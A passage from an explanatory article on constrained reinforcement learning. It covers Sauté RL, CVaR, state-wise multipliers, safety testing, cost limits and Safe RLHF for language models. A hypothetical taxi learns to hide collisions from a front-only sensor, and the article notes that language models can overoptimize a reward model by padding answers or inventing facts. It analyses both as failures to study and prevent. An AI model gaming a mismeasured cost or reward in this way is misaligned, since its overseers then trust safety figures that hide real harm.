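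Estimating CVaR takes far more data than estimating an average. With q = 0.05, a batch of 30 episodes contains only one or two from the worst 5%, and dividing by q multiplies any error in measuring them by 20. To learn from 30 bad episodes, the designer needs batches of about 600, or 600,000 steps if each episode lasts 1,000.

### A limit that every episode must meet

The strictest limit on episode totals requires Z ≤ d with probability one. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left earns a reward of 1 and does damage of 1, and a move to the right stops both. Under an average damage limit of 5, the best policy that doesn't keep track of the damage done so far moves left with probability 5/6 each time. It earns 5 on average, but it does no damage in one episode out of six and damage of 15 or more in about one in 15. A policy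 that does keep track can move left exactly five times and then right, which also earns 5 and always does damage of 5.

In this example the stricter limit doesn't reduce the reward, because the agent only has to count. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. It keeps the same learning algorithm but changes the environment in two ways.

First, the agent observes the share of its budget that remains. This share z starts at 1 and falls by c/d at each step, where c is the cost of the step and d is the limit. With a limit of 25, a robot that has spent 20 steps in hazards, at a cost of 1 each, observes z = 0.2. Because costs are never negative, the total cost stays within the limit exactly when z never drops below zero.

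Second, the environment replaces the reward once the budget is overspent:

reward = r if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

where n is a large number. The method has no multiplier, and it worked with PPO, TRPO, SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment.

With an infinite n, any chance of exceeding the limit would make a policy's expected score infinitely bad, so an optimal policy with a finite score meets the limit with probability one. In practice n is finite, and the guarantee holds only approximately. If the total penalty for exceeding the limit is 200, a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so is worth taking for any gain above 0.2. The designer is therefore using a fixed penalty again, although it applies only beyond the limit. The choice of n mattered little on a task of balancing a double pendulum with a limit of 40. For values of n from 0 to 100,000, the 95th percentile of cost stayed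 between 39.4 and 39.7. The largest values led to a few more violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

Hiding the remaining budget from the agent did more harm. On the double pendulum, the agent left part of the budget unused and earned much less reward, presumably because it couldn't tell when it was close to the limit. When the agent can see its remaining budget, a designer can also change the limit without retraining, by starting the agent with a different budget. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to limits of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only at 60.

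The double pendulum also shows that an average limit can be too weak even when the environment has no randomness. CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the limit on average but favoured reward from some starting positions and safety from others.

### The Car Goal comparison

Sootla and colleagues also tested their method on a modified Safety Gym task in which a car has to reach a goal beside a hazard. The hazard stays in the same place, the car starts at a random position, and each step inside the hazard adds 1 to the cost. They state a limit of 20 for the same task with the Point robot. For the car, they say only that they set the limit to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was 19.88.

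| Method | Return | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID control | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods with an average limit met it, yet at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost more than twice the limit. The unconstrained agent already met the limit on average, so meeting it required little change in behaviour, and the high-cost episodes aren't a failure of the algorithms. A tighter average limit would also have reduced these episodes, but the experiment doesn't show by how much or at what loss of return.

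Sauté's results are much better, but some episodes still exceeded the limit. If the 99th percentile is 0, at most 1% of episodes had any cost, and those episodes must have averaged at least 0.22/0.01 = 22, which is above the limit. The reward may explain why these costs were so large. Once the budget is gone, the agent receives −n at each step whatever it does, so its only reason to leave the hazard is to finish the episode sooner.

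The CVaR method missed its target by more. Its 99th percentile was 39, so the worst 1% of episodes averaged at least 39, although the limit was about 20.

Compared with unconstrained TRPO, return fell by only about 5% for Sauté and 8% for CVaR. But the comparison somewhat favours Sauté, because the researchers tuned its settings and left CPO and Lagrangian TRPO at their defaults. The figures also come from training episodes, not from a separate test of the finished policies.

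Sootla and colleagues used a stationary hazard and avoided random layouts because some might have been impossible to solve. An almost-sure limit can be met only if the agent can stay within budget from every start and under every possible disturbance. If the robot can't stay within budget in one layout out of 1,000, no policy meets the almost-sure limit, but a policy could still meet an average limit.

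Sauté also doesn't prevent violations while the agent learns, and the Sauté paper doesn't cover problems with several limits. Each limit would add another number for the agent to observe, and according to the paper, learning would then probably take more experience than with a Lagrangian method.

### A limit in every state

An average over all episodes lets a robot offset many violations in crowded rooms with few in open ones. A state-wise limit removes this option by requiring

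V_c(s) ≤ d in every state s,

where V_c(s) is the expected cost still to come from s. A stricter version limits the cost of each single step with probability one. According to Wachi and colleagues, researchers use this version for applications such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, and its algorithms typically aim to keep the agent safe during training too. To do so, they need information that an untrained agent lacks. Sootla and colleagues name partial knowledge of how the environment behaves and a safe policy to start from as common assumptions.

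To enforce V_c(s) ≤ d, the Lagrangian method can use a multiplier network, which calculates a separate λ(s) for each state. A single multiplier would make the penalty too high in open rooms and too low in crowded ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) explains why these networks' multipliers fluctuate.

Each multiplier lags behind the policy, as a single multiplier does, and the network spreads the resulting errors to other states. If λ(s) rises inside a hazard, it also rises in similar states nearby, including safe ones. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the network trains mostly on data from elsewhere, so λ(s) inside the hazard can fall too low. The robot may then return to the hazard.

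The usual gradient update also changes λ(s) by the wrong amount. Suppose the network is λ(s) = w · x(s), with one weight w and one input x, such as closeness to a hazard. If the future cost exceeds the limit by e, the ordinary rule would raise λ(s) by ηe. A gradient step instead raises w by ηe · x, which raises λ(s) by ηe · x². The increase is nine times the intended amount at x = 3 and a quarter of it at x = 0.5.

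The paper's remedy calculates the value that each multiplier should have,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ(V_c(s) − d)),

and trains the network to predict these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. The training takes five small steps after every 200 policy updates. The policy's penalty also includes the term in ρ, as in the augmented Lagrangian described earlier. While violations remain large, the algorithm raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a cap of 5.

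On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five runs each, the paper reports that its method balanced return and cost better than seven other methods. When the researchers kept the rest of the method but trained the network with ordinary gradient steps, the swings grew again, which supports their explanation. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, the multipliers fell inside obstacles, which a fast robot leaves sooner, and rose around the obstacles, where it needs more room to brake.

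The convergence proof is less reassuring because it assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that return and cost have a convex structure in the policy. Deep networks don't generally have this structure. The theory also uses a limit of zero, while the experiments use 0.1 to prevent excessive caution. With a limit of zero, V_c(s) − d can't be negative, so the target is never lower than the current multiplier, and a penalty that has risen too far never comes down.

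### Testing a policy before accepting it

All of these methods try to produce a policy that meets a stricter limit, but the designer still has to check whether it does. Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make this check part of the algorithm. The algorithm sets aside some of the data, chooses a candidate policy using the rest, and tests the candidate on the data it set aside. It returns the policy only if the test shows with high confidence, for example 95%, that the policy meets the limit, and otherwise returns no policy.

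For an average limit, the test can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for quantities that have a known maximum. If B is the highest possible cost of an episode and n is the number of held-out episodes, then with 95% confidence

true average ≤ measured average + B √(ln 20 / 2n).

In Safety Gym, B is 1,000. With 1,000 test episodes, the added margin is about 39, so even a policy with no violations in the test could not be confirmed to meet a limit of 25. Confirming a policy that averages 20 requires a margin of no more than 5, which takes about 60,000 episodes. Tighter bounds need fewer episodes if costs rarely come near the maximum.

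Chance constraints can be easier to test, because each episode counts only as good or bad. If a policy completes 299 episodes without a bad one, its bad-episode rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a bad one.

The test data must not have been used to train the policy, and the designer can't keep testing new candidates on the same data. If 20 policies are all slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 64%.

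Running the test on a real machine exposes the machine to any harm the policy causes. The test can instead use recordings from an earlier controller, giving more weight to the episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. This works well only if the new policy behaves similarly to the earlier controller. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the earlier controller to choose each action in a recording of 100 steps, that episode receives a weight of about 14,000, and a few such episodes can determine the result.

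## How should the limit and the cost be chosen?

A designer can start from a rate of harm that someone already accepts, such as the rate at which human operators cause it, and convert that rate into cost per episode. A limit of zero is easier to defend, but agents trained with it often fail at the task and still cause some harm. Any limit covers only the harms counted in the cost, and a policy that meets the limit in training may exceed it once conditions change.

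### Does extra safety ever stop mattering?

Ray and colleagues claim that safety has a saturation point but give no evidence for it, and the claim fits temperatures better than collisions. Even where a physical threshold exists, the designer can put it into the cost function instead of the limit. A robot that passes a person at three metres is hardly safer than one that passes at two, so the cost could be 1 for every pass closer than two metres and 0 for the others. The limit d then applies to the number of passes that are too close, and five of those are still better than ten.

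A positive limit on collisions therefore needs a different justification, usually that avoiding the last few collisions would give up too much reward. The taxi that chooses its speed earns 12√d under a limit of d collisions a day. Lowering the limit from 4 to 3 reduces its earnings by 3.22, while lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces them by 12. A designer who stops at 1 has decided that avoiding the last collision would lose too much in earnings. The designer makes the same trade-off between reward and harm when setting a fixed penalty, but here sets it in collisions per day, and the multiplier λ shows afterwards how much reward the limit gave up. The choice doesn't carry over to other systems, since Spoor and colleagues found that the same limit can be strict on one task and loose on another.

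### Starting from a rate that people accept

Suppose human drivers have two collisions per million kilometres, and an episode is a trip of 10 kilometres. Matching the human rate gives

d = 10 × 2 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002 collisions per trip.

A training algorithm can hardly use this number. With batches of 30 trips, a policy exactly at the limit has a collision in about one batch out of 1,700, so almost every update to λ is based on data without a collision. The designer could instead limit a more frequent warning sign, such as braking too late. If one late braking in 5,000 ends in a collision, the equivalent limit is 0.1 late brakings per trip. But that ratio comes from human drivers, and an agent with different habits could brake late less often and still collide more.

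A risk budget starts from the total harm an operator will accept. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, each for 10,000 episodes a year, and accepts at most one injury a year. That allows one injury in 10 million episodes. If one unsafe contact in 100,000 injures someone, the limit is 0.01 unsafe contacts per episode. Safety Gym's limit of 25 is 2,500 times higher, if each unsafe step counts as one contact. Even if the robots become no more dangerous, doubling the fleet halves the limit per episode when the company still accepts only one injury a year.

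The limit can also come from professional standards. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients with diabetes. Clinicians already aim to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, and their standard measure of success is the share of time a patient spends in that range. The researchers' examples of safety requirements are more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index.

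Even here, someone has to convert the standard into a cost limit, because the training cost was a different quantity. It combined the predicted change in risk over the next two hours with penalties for intervening too often. Kwon and colleagues checked that accumulated cost rises with the risk index, but a designer can't work out from a correlation alone which value of d corresponds to 80% of time in range. The designer has to train agents and measure their time in range. Because the cost mixes medical danger with inconvenience, an agent could also offset more of one with less of the other under a single limit, which separate limits would prevent.

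A designer may also want a margin below the number that the standard gives, to allow for errors in measurement. For agents that learn from recorded data, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) puts the resulting loss of return in proportion to

margin / room,

where the room is how far below the limit some policy can stay. The margin is cheap if the limit is easy to meet and expensive if the agent can barely meet it.

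### A limit of zero

Many guarantees require a policy that stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero. This is a problem where a single collision is unacceptable and zero seems the obvious limit. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method* shows that without such a policy, no algorithm that learns only from recorded data can be sure of meeting its limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes a method for keeping an agent within its limit, with high probability, throughout training. The method assumes that the limit is above zero and that the agent already knows a policy strictly below it. "Zero violation" in the title therefore means never exceeding a positive limit, so some harm can still occur.

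At d = 0, the usual update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_c,

which can raise λ but never lower it. Suppose the speed-choosing taxi starts at λ = 2 with η = 0.1. It drives at a speed of 6/λ and has 36/λ² collisions a day, so λ keeps rising, though more and more slowly. After 1,000 updates, λ is about 22, and the taxi has 0.07 collisions a day and earns 3.3. After a million updates, λ is about 221 and the taxi earns 0.33. It never reaches zero collisions, and its earnings keep shrinking.

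If the agent can reach a cost of exactly zero, λ stops rising but does not fall. The taxi, which can drive carefully, drive recklessly or park, would end up parked once λ passed 800. A neural network that samples its actions from a probability distribution will nearly always have some chance of a violation, and each batch that contains one raises the penalty permanently.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tested low limits on Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a limit of zero, neither reached zero cost, even after training converged. The researchers then tried negative limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward dropped sharply, because CPO ignores reward whenever it can't bring the predicted cost within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian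 behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, cut the limit from Safety Gym's usual 25 to zero in tasks where a robot pushes a box to a goal. They trained each method with four random seeds and tested the final policies for 50 episodes each. In their own method, a learned policy, with no cost or limit, chooses a nearby point to head for, a planner computes a path to it that avoids every obstacle, and a separate controller follows the path. The table gives the share of episodes in which the box reached the goal, followed by the number of unsafe steps per episode.

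| Robot and clutter | Learned policy with planner | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, some | 84%, 0.00 | 77%, 5.04 | 0%, 8.34 | 8%, 1.39 |
| Car, some | 88%, 0.00 | 83%, 14.44 | 2%, 2.28 | 11%, 3.64 |
| Point, dense | 57%, 0.00 | 40%, 27.40 | 3%, 4.81 | 2%, 4.73 |
| Car, dense | 58%, 0.25 | 38%, 41.58 | 1%, 54.02 | 0%, 7.28 |

The Lagrangian agents almost never finished the task, and they still violated the limit. CPO often finished it, but at a cost far above zero. Yang and colleagues attribute the Lagrangian agents' failure to the stricter limit, which they say made training unstable. But they didn't run the same code with a limit of 25, and pushing a box is among Safety Gym's harder tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of the failure the limit caused.

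The planner also had an easier problem, because it assumes stationary obstacles, a sensor that locates them and advance knowledge of which objects are harmful to touch. Where those assumptions hold, using a planner to enforce the ban looks much better than relying on the multiplier. The researchers repeated the comparison on a real robot arm with ten layouts. Neither method had any violations, but the planner version pushed the box to the goal eight times and TRPO-Lagrangian never did.

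### Loosening the budget during training

A designer who chooses a positive limit doesn't have to apply it from the start of training. In *Sauté RL*, the agent observes how much of its cost budget remains. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) keep this idea and start training with a strict budget, then loosen it in stages. They had noticed that agents with lower budgets had smaller bursts of cost, and suggest that such agents quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe.

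On Safety Gym, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. If each of the four budgets applied for a quarter of training and the agent met each one exactly, it would average 17.5 unsafe steps per episode, 30% below a constant 25. Sootla and colleagues combined the schedule with PID control of λ and tested it with the Point and Car robots, using five runs per task. Returns were about the same as with PID control alone, and the cost rate over training was generally lower. The agent needed more training experience because it in effect learns a series of policies.

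A fixed schedule can't respond if the agent starts breaking its budget, so the paper proposes two automatic versions. One is a controller that raises the budget when the measured cost is below the scheduled level and lowers it when the cost is above. The other is a second, very simple learning agent that moves the budget up or down a list of values. It receives 2 points for lowering the budget when the cost is well above it, 2 for raising it when the cost is well below, and loses a point for moving the wrong way. On a simulated pendulum where every episode had to meet the limit, both versions reduced the number of episodes that exceeded it, but neither prevented a burst of violations at the start.

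The schedule assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the list. If the first budget is too strict, the agent may never learn anything useful, like the beginner taxi that stays parked. The ADRC method described earlier avoids this by starting the budget at the agent's current cost and tightening it towards d, but it allows more harm early on.

### A new budget at every deployment

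An operator may also want to change the limit after training, for example to run the same robot in a warehouse at night and in a shop during the day. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that receive a new task and a new budget together and must adapt without changes to their networks. Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate recorded histories of an agent improving at a task. On a new task, the network then improves by taking its own history of actions, rewards and costs as input.

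The histories came from a teacher that explores more when more of its budget remains. Once it has found the goal (or, in tasks with a hidden speed limit, broken that limit for the first time), it switches to the best behaviour it knows that fits the remaining budget. In one set of histories the starting budget was always the maximum, and in the other it varied at random. Agents trained on the varied set reached the goal nearly twice as often in two navigation tasks, and in a grid world they exceeded their budgets 8 to 10 percentage points less often.

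The paper also adds a multiplier that works after deployment. It starts at zero, and after each episode with total cost C and budget B the agent applies

λ ← λ + η (C − B) / B_max,

keeping λ between zero and a preset maximum. B_max is the largest budget used in training. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost). In the simulated HalfCheetah robot, η is 10 and B_max is 15. An episode with a cost of 16 under a budget of 10 therefore raises λ by 4, unless it reaches its maximum.

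On unseen tasks in five environments, agents with the multiplier had a lower average cost than agents without it in all five, and a lower final return in four. Kwon and colleagues also report how often the agents exceeded their budgets and by how much:

| | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, without the multiplier | 35.6% | 6 |
| Ant, with the multiplier | 18.4% | 12 |
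| HalfCheetah, without | 12.3% | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, with | 15.8% | 13 |

The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement on Ant. When the researchers held it at zero in the new agents, those agents exceeded their budgets in 21.0% of episodes, so most of the drop from 35.6% occurred without it. The two kinds of agent learn to choose actions in the same way, so the difference between 35.6% and 21.0% probably reflects chance variation between the three training runs. Turning the multiplier on lowered the share to 18.4% but raised the average excess over all episodes from 1.56 to 2.23. Predicting only the next step's cost may be part of the problem, since an action can be harmless now and lead to a large cost later.

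### Harms that the cost misses

Even with a carefully chosen limit, the agent responds only to the recorded cost, so critics say that constraints only move the problem of a badly written reward to the cost function. A harm that the designer omits, like the vase in Safety Gym's easier Goal task, adds nothing to the recorded cost. A badly measured harm can be worse, because the recorded cost makes the agent look safe.

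Suppose the taxi with a limit of 0.3 collisions a day has a sensor only on its front bumper. Besides careful and reckless driving, it finds a third style that completes 8.5 trips and has 1.1 collisions a day, of which 1 is at the rear. The sensor records 0.1, the same as for careful driving, and the taxi earns 85 instead of 80. The best policy under the recorded cost uses the third style on 80% of days and drives recklessly on the rest. It earns 92, and the sensor records 0.3 collisions a day, while the real number is 1.1.

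At a fixed fine of 30, the taxi would have driven recklessly, earning 87 after fines, compared with 82 for the third style. Above a fine of 35, the third style earns more. Raising the penalty, whether a designer or an algorithm does it, therefore moves the collisions to the rear bumper without preventing them. The adjusting rule can't detect these collisions because it uses the same sensor. An operator could find them by inspecting the cars for damage, which is a good reason to keep one measure of harm out of training.

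A cost can also count the right harm and still be hard to learn from. He and colleagues suspected that a cost that is 0 until something goes wrong gives the agent too little warning. They replaced it with a cost for every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest obstacle:

c_t = max(0, previous distance − current distance).

With the same cost function, CPO quickly stopped violating the original constraint but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward.

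Their remedy is to search automatically for an additional cost. They generated 50 small random networks as candidate cost functions, trained agents with each one added to the original cost, and kept the 10% that led to the fewest violations under the original cost. They then changed these at random to produce the next generation. They report that agents trained with the resulting cost had zero violations in all their test environments, with rewards comparable to those of ordinary agents. But each generation takes 100 training runs, because every candidate is tested with two algorithms. The search also still relies on the original cost to count the harm, so it would not have found the taxi's rear collisions.

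### Learning the cost from people

Ray and colleagues reply that algorithms can learn the cost from people. They conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes this learning easier, because the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search. They also conjecture that learned costs transfer well between tasks. This is plausible for truly general rules, but a cost learned from people who steer around every object would be wrong for a robot that has to push a box.

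Inverse constraint learning infers a cost from demonstrations. The method assumes that an expert was maximising a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version that alternates between two steps:

```
policy: maximise  J_r(π)  subject to  J_c(π) ≤ J_c(expert)
cost:   choose the c that maximises  J_c(π) − J_c(expert)
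```

Suppose an expert taxi driver always avoids a street with a school. The learner starts without a constraint and takes that street because it is faster. The second step assigns a cost to the street, since the learner uses it and the expert doesn't. If the learner next cuts through a car park, the car park also gets a cost. The process ends when no candidate cost separates the learner from the expert. The expert's own cost serves as the limit, a form of human baseline, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

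The method can learn about a danger only if the reward gives a reason to go near it. If a second school stands on a slow route, neither driver goes there, and the street gets no cost. If a later task made that route attractive, the taxi would drive past the school. Demonstrations from several tasks reduce this problem. The method can also assign a cost to a safe street, if the expert avoids it only because it is noisy and the known reward doesn't include noise.

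A learned constraint may also fail to transfer to a different machine, even when a rule such as "do not hit the wall" applies to both. The backward reachable tube in the title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. An expert avoids these states as well as failure itself, so a constraint learned from the expert can rule them out too. A good driver, for example, never heads towards a wall 10 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour. Which states these are depends on how quickly the vehicle can stop, so a constraint learned from a light car would let a heavy truck get too close to the wall.

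Collecting demonstrations also takes a lot of work. According to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), existing methods may need many of them to learn a constraint accurately. The paper's method chooses which demonstrations to generate next by how much each would help in learning the constraint.

### When conditions change after training

A policy can exceed its limit after deployment even if the policy itself doesn't change. Suppose a robot averages 10 unsafe steps in open rooms and 70 in crowded ones. If a quarter of the training rooms are crowded, it averages 25 in training. In a building where half the rooms are crowded, the same policy averages 40.

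Kwon and colleagues measured this effect for eight constrained algorithms in their diabetes experiments. They trained each agent on one simulated patient, then tested it on nine others with the same type of diabetes. The patients differed in ways the agent couldn't observe, such as their sensitivity to insulin.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
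|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both example requirements, 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. None met either requirement on new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for all seven, so the choice among them made little difference to the drop. For PPO-Lagrangian, the drop means about 2.4 more hours a day outside the target range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, showed no drop only because it had already failed on the training patients. Training on a single patient is a severe test, and agents trained on a varied group would probably show a smaller drop.

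Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that checks the trained policy's recommendations before the patient receives them. A separate network forecasts the patient's glucose for each likely dose and meal, and adapts its forecasts to the patient's recent data. The shield makes an action less likely if the forecast rises too high or falls below 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates.

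In patients with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump, the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 14 percentage points to 93%, and CPO's by almost as much to 95%. In patients without a pump, PPO-Lagrangian gained only 4 points, and glucose levels fluctuated more. The shield barely helped PCPO, because the shield can only choose among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability.

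If the forecast is too high by more than the margin of 10 in at most 5% of cases, for example, an action that passes the check is guaranteed to keep glucose above 70 with at least 95% probability over the forecast period. An unannounced meal or acute stress can make the forecast wrong by more than 10, and so far the shield has worked only on simulated patients.

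## Can language models be trained this way?

Researchers have trained small language models with a penalty on harmful answers that is adjusted during training, and the models then gave far fewer of them. The algorithms are much the same as those used for robots. The main difficulty is measuring harm, because another model usually has to judge whether text is harmful, and the limit applies to that model's scores.

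### Learning from human comparisons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher.

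The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and R is the score. A lead of one point means that 73% of people would choose A. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

Developers want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and the two can conflict. A model that refuses every request harms nobody and is useless. If people give one overall preference, each of them has to decide how to weigh the two qualities. Developers can instead train a separate model for each quality and combine the scores:

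score = helpfulness − ν × harm

The weight ν is a fixed penalty, so it has the drawbacks described earlier. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) say that setting such weights by hand and keeping them fixed is common practice for large models.

### A penalty on drifting from the original model

An adjusted penalty appeared in RLHF as early as 2019, for a different purpose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. A model that only pursues a high score can drift into incoherent text. The reward model has learned nothing about such text, so its scores there mean little. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

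reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, ρ is the original model and π is the model in training. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between the two models.

With the same fixed β, runs that started from different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

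```
e ← (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2
β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)
```

One of their tests had a target divergence of 8. At 8.8, the rule raises β by 1%. At 12, the model is 50% over the target, but the cap on e limits the increase to 2% per update, so β takes about 35 updates to double.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller. But each β is computed from the previous one, so the rule accumulates past errors, as the usual update for λ does.

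In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) later made the adjustment finer by choosing a separate β for each pair of answers. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the Lagrangian method to limit harmful answers. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or violations of privacy. They then compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

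Crowdworkers also agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5%) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, training minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

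where s is 1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term ranks the two answers. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without them, a limit on C would have no meaning, since adding 5 to every score would leave the first term unchanged.

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the expected cost instead:

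E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. Unlike a count of collisions, this cost can go below zero, so a limit of −3 is achievable and leaves some margin. Negative costs also let very safe answers offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of 6 average −3, so a model can meet the limit while one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

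The multiplier changes on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C̄ − d)

C̄ is a moving average of the cost, and α was 0.04 in the last two rounds. If the average cost is −1 and the limit is −3, the cost exceeds the limit by 2. The update then raises λ by about 8% when λ = 1, but by only 0.8% when λ = 0.1. A multiplier that has fallen very low therefore takes a long time to recover if the model starts giving harmful answers again.

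The policy update is the same as in PPO-Lagrangian, including the division by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues put half of the penalty for drifting from the original model into the reward and half into the cost, so its weight stays the same whatever the value of λ.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. In each of three rounds, they generated answers with the latest model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts to attack the model and added those that exposed weaknesses to the prompt set.

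Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would find its answer more helpful than Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time, so it didn't become safer just by refusing everything.

The drop from 53% to 2% reflects the whole procedure, since each round added labels and prompts as well as adjusting λ. A fixed penalty with the same new data might also have removed many harmful answers. The team built its own evaluation set, partly from the same attacks that supplied training prompts, although it held out a tenth of them for testing.

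A comparison with seven fixed weights shows more clearly what the adjustment contributed. The lowest weights (0.01 and 0.5) and the highest (5, 10 and 100) improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. This favours the adjusted penalty, but only two of the seven weights were in the useful range, and a finer search might have found a better one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a return to a fixed penalty.

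### Stopping before a reward misleads

A limit can also keep training from optimising a reward too far. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that optimising its score too much can make the true quality worse. For example, a language model might write ever longer answers or invent facts that make it sound like an expert.

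Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look for the reward level at which overoptimization starts, which they call the proxy point, and train the model to reach that level without exceeding it. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. One measured how closely the line matched a human reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers averaged several other measures of text quality and variety and treated that average as the true quality.

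To find the proxy points, the researchers first trained models on each reward alone, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Quality rose with the reward and then fell. But the two rewards are correlated, so raising one changes how much of the other is useful. To account for this, the researchers fitted a smooth surface to the results, with the two rewards as coordinates and quality as the height, and used the reward values at its highest point as the targets.

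Their best method solves

minimise KL(π, π₀) subject to R₁ = θ₁ and R₂ = θ₂,

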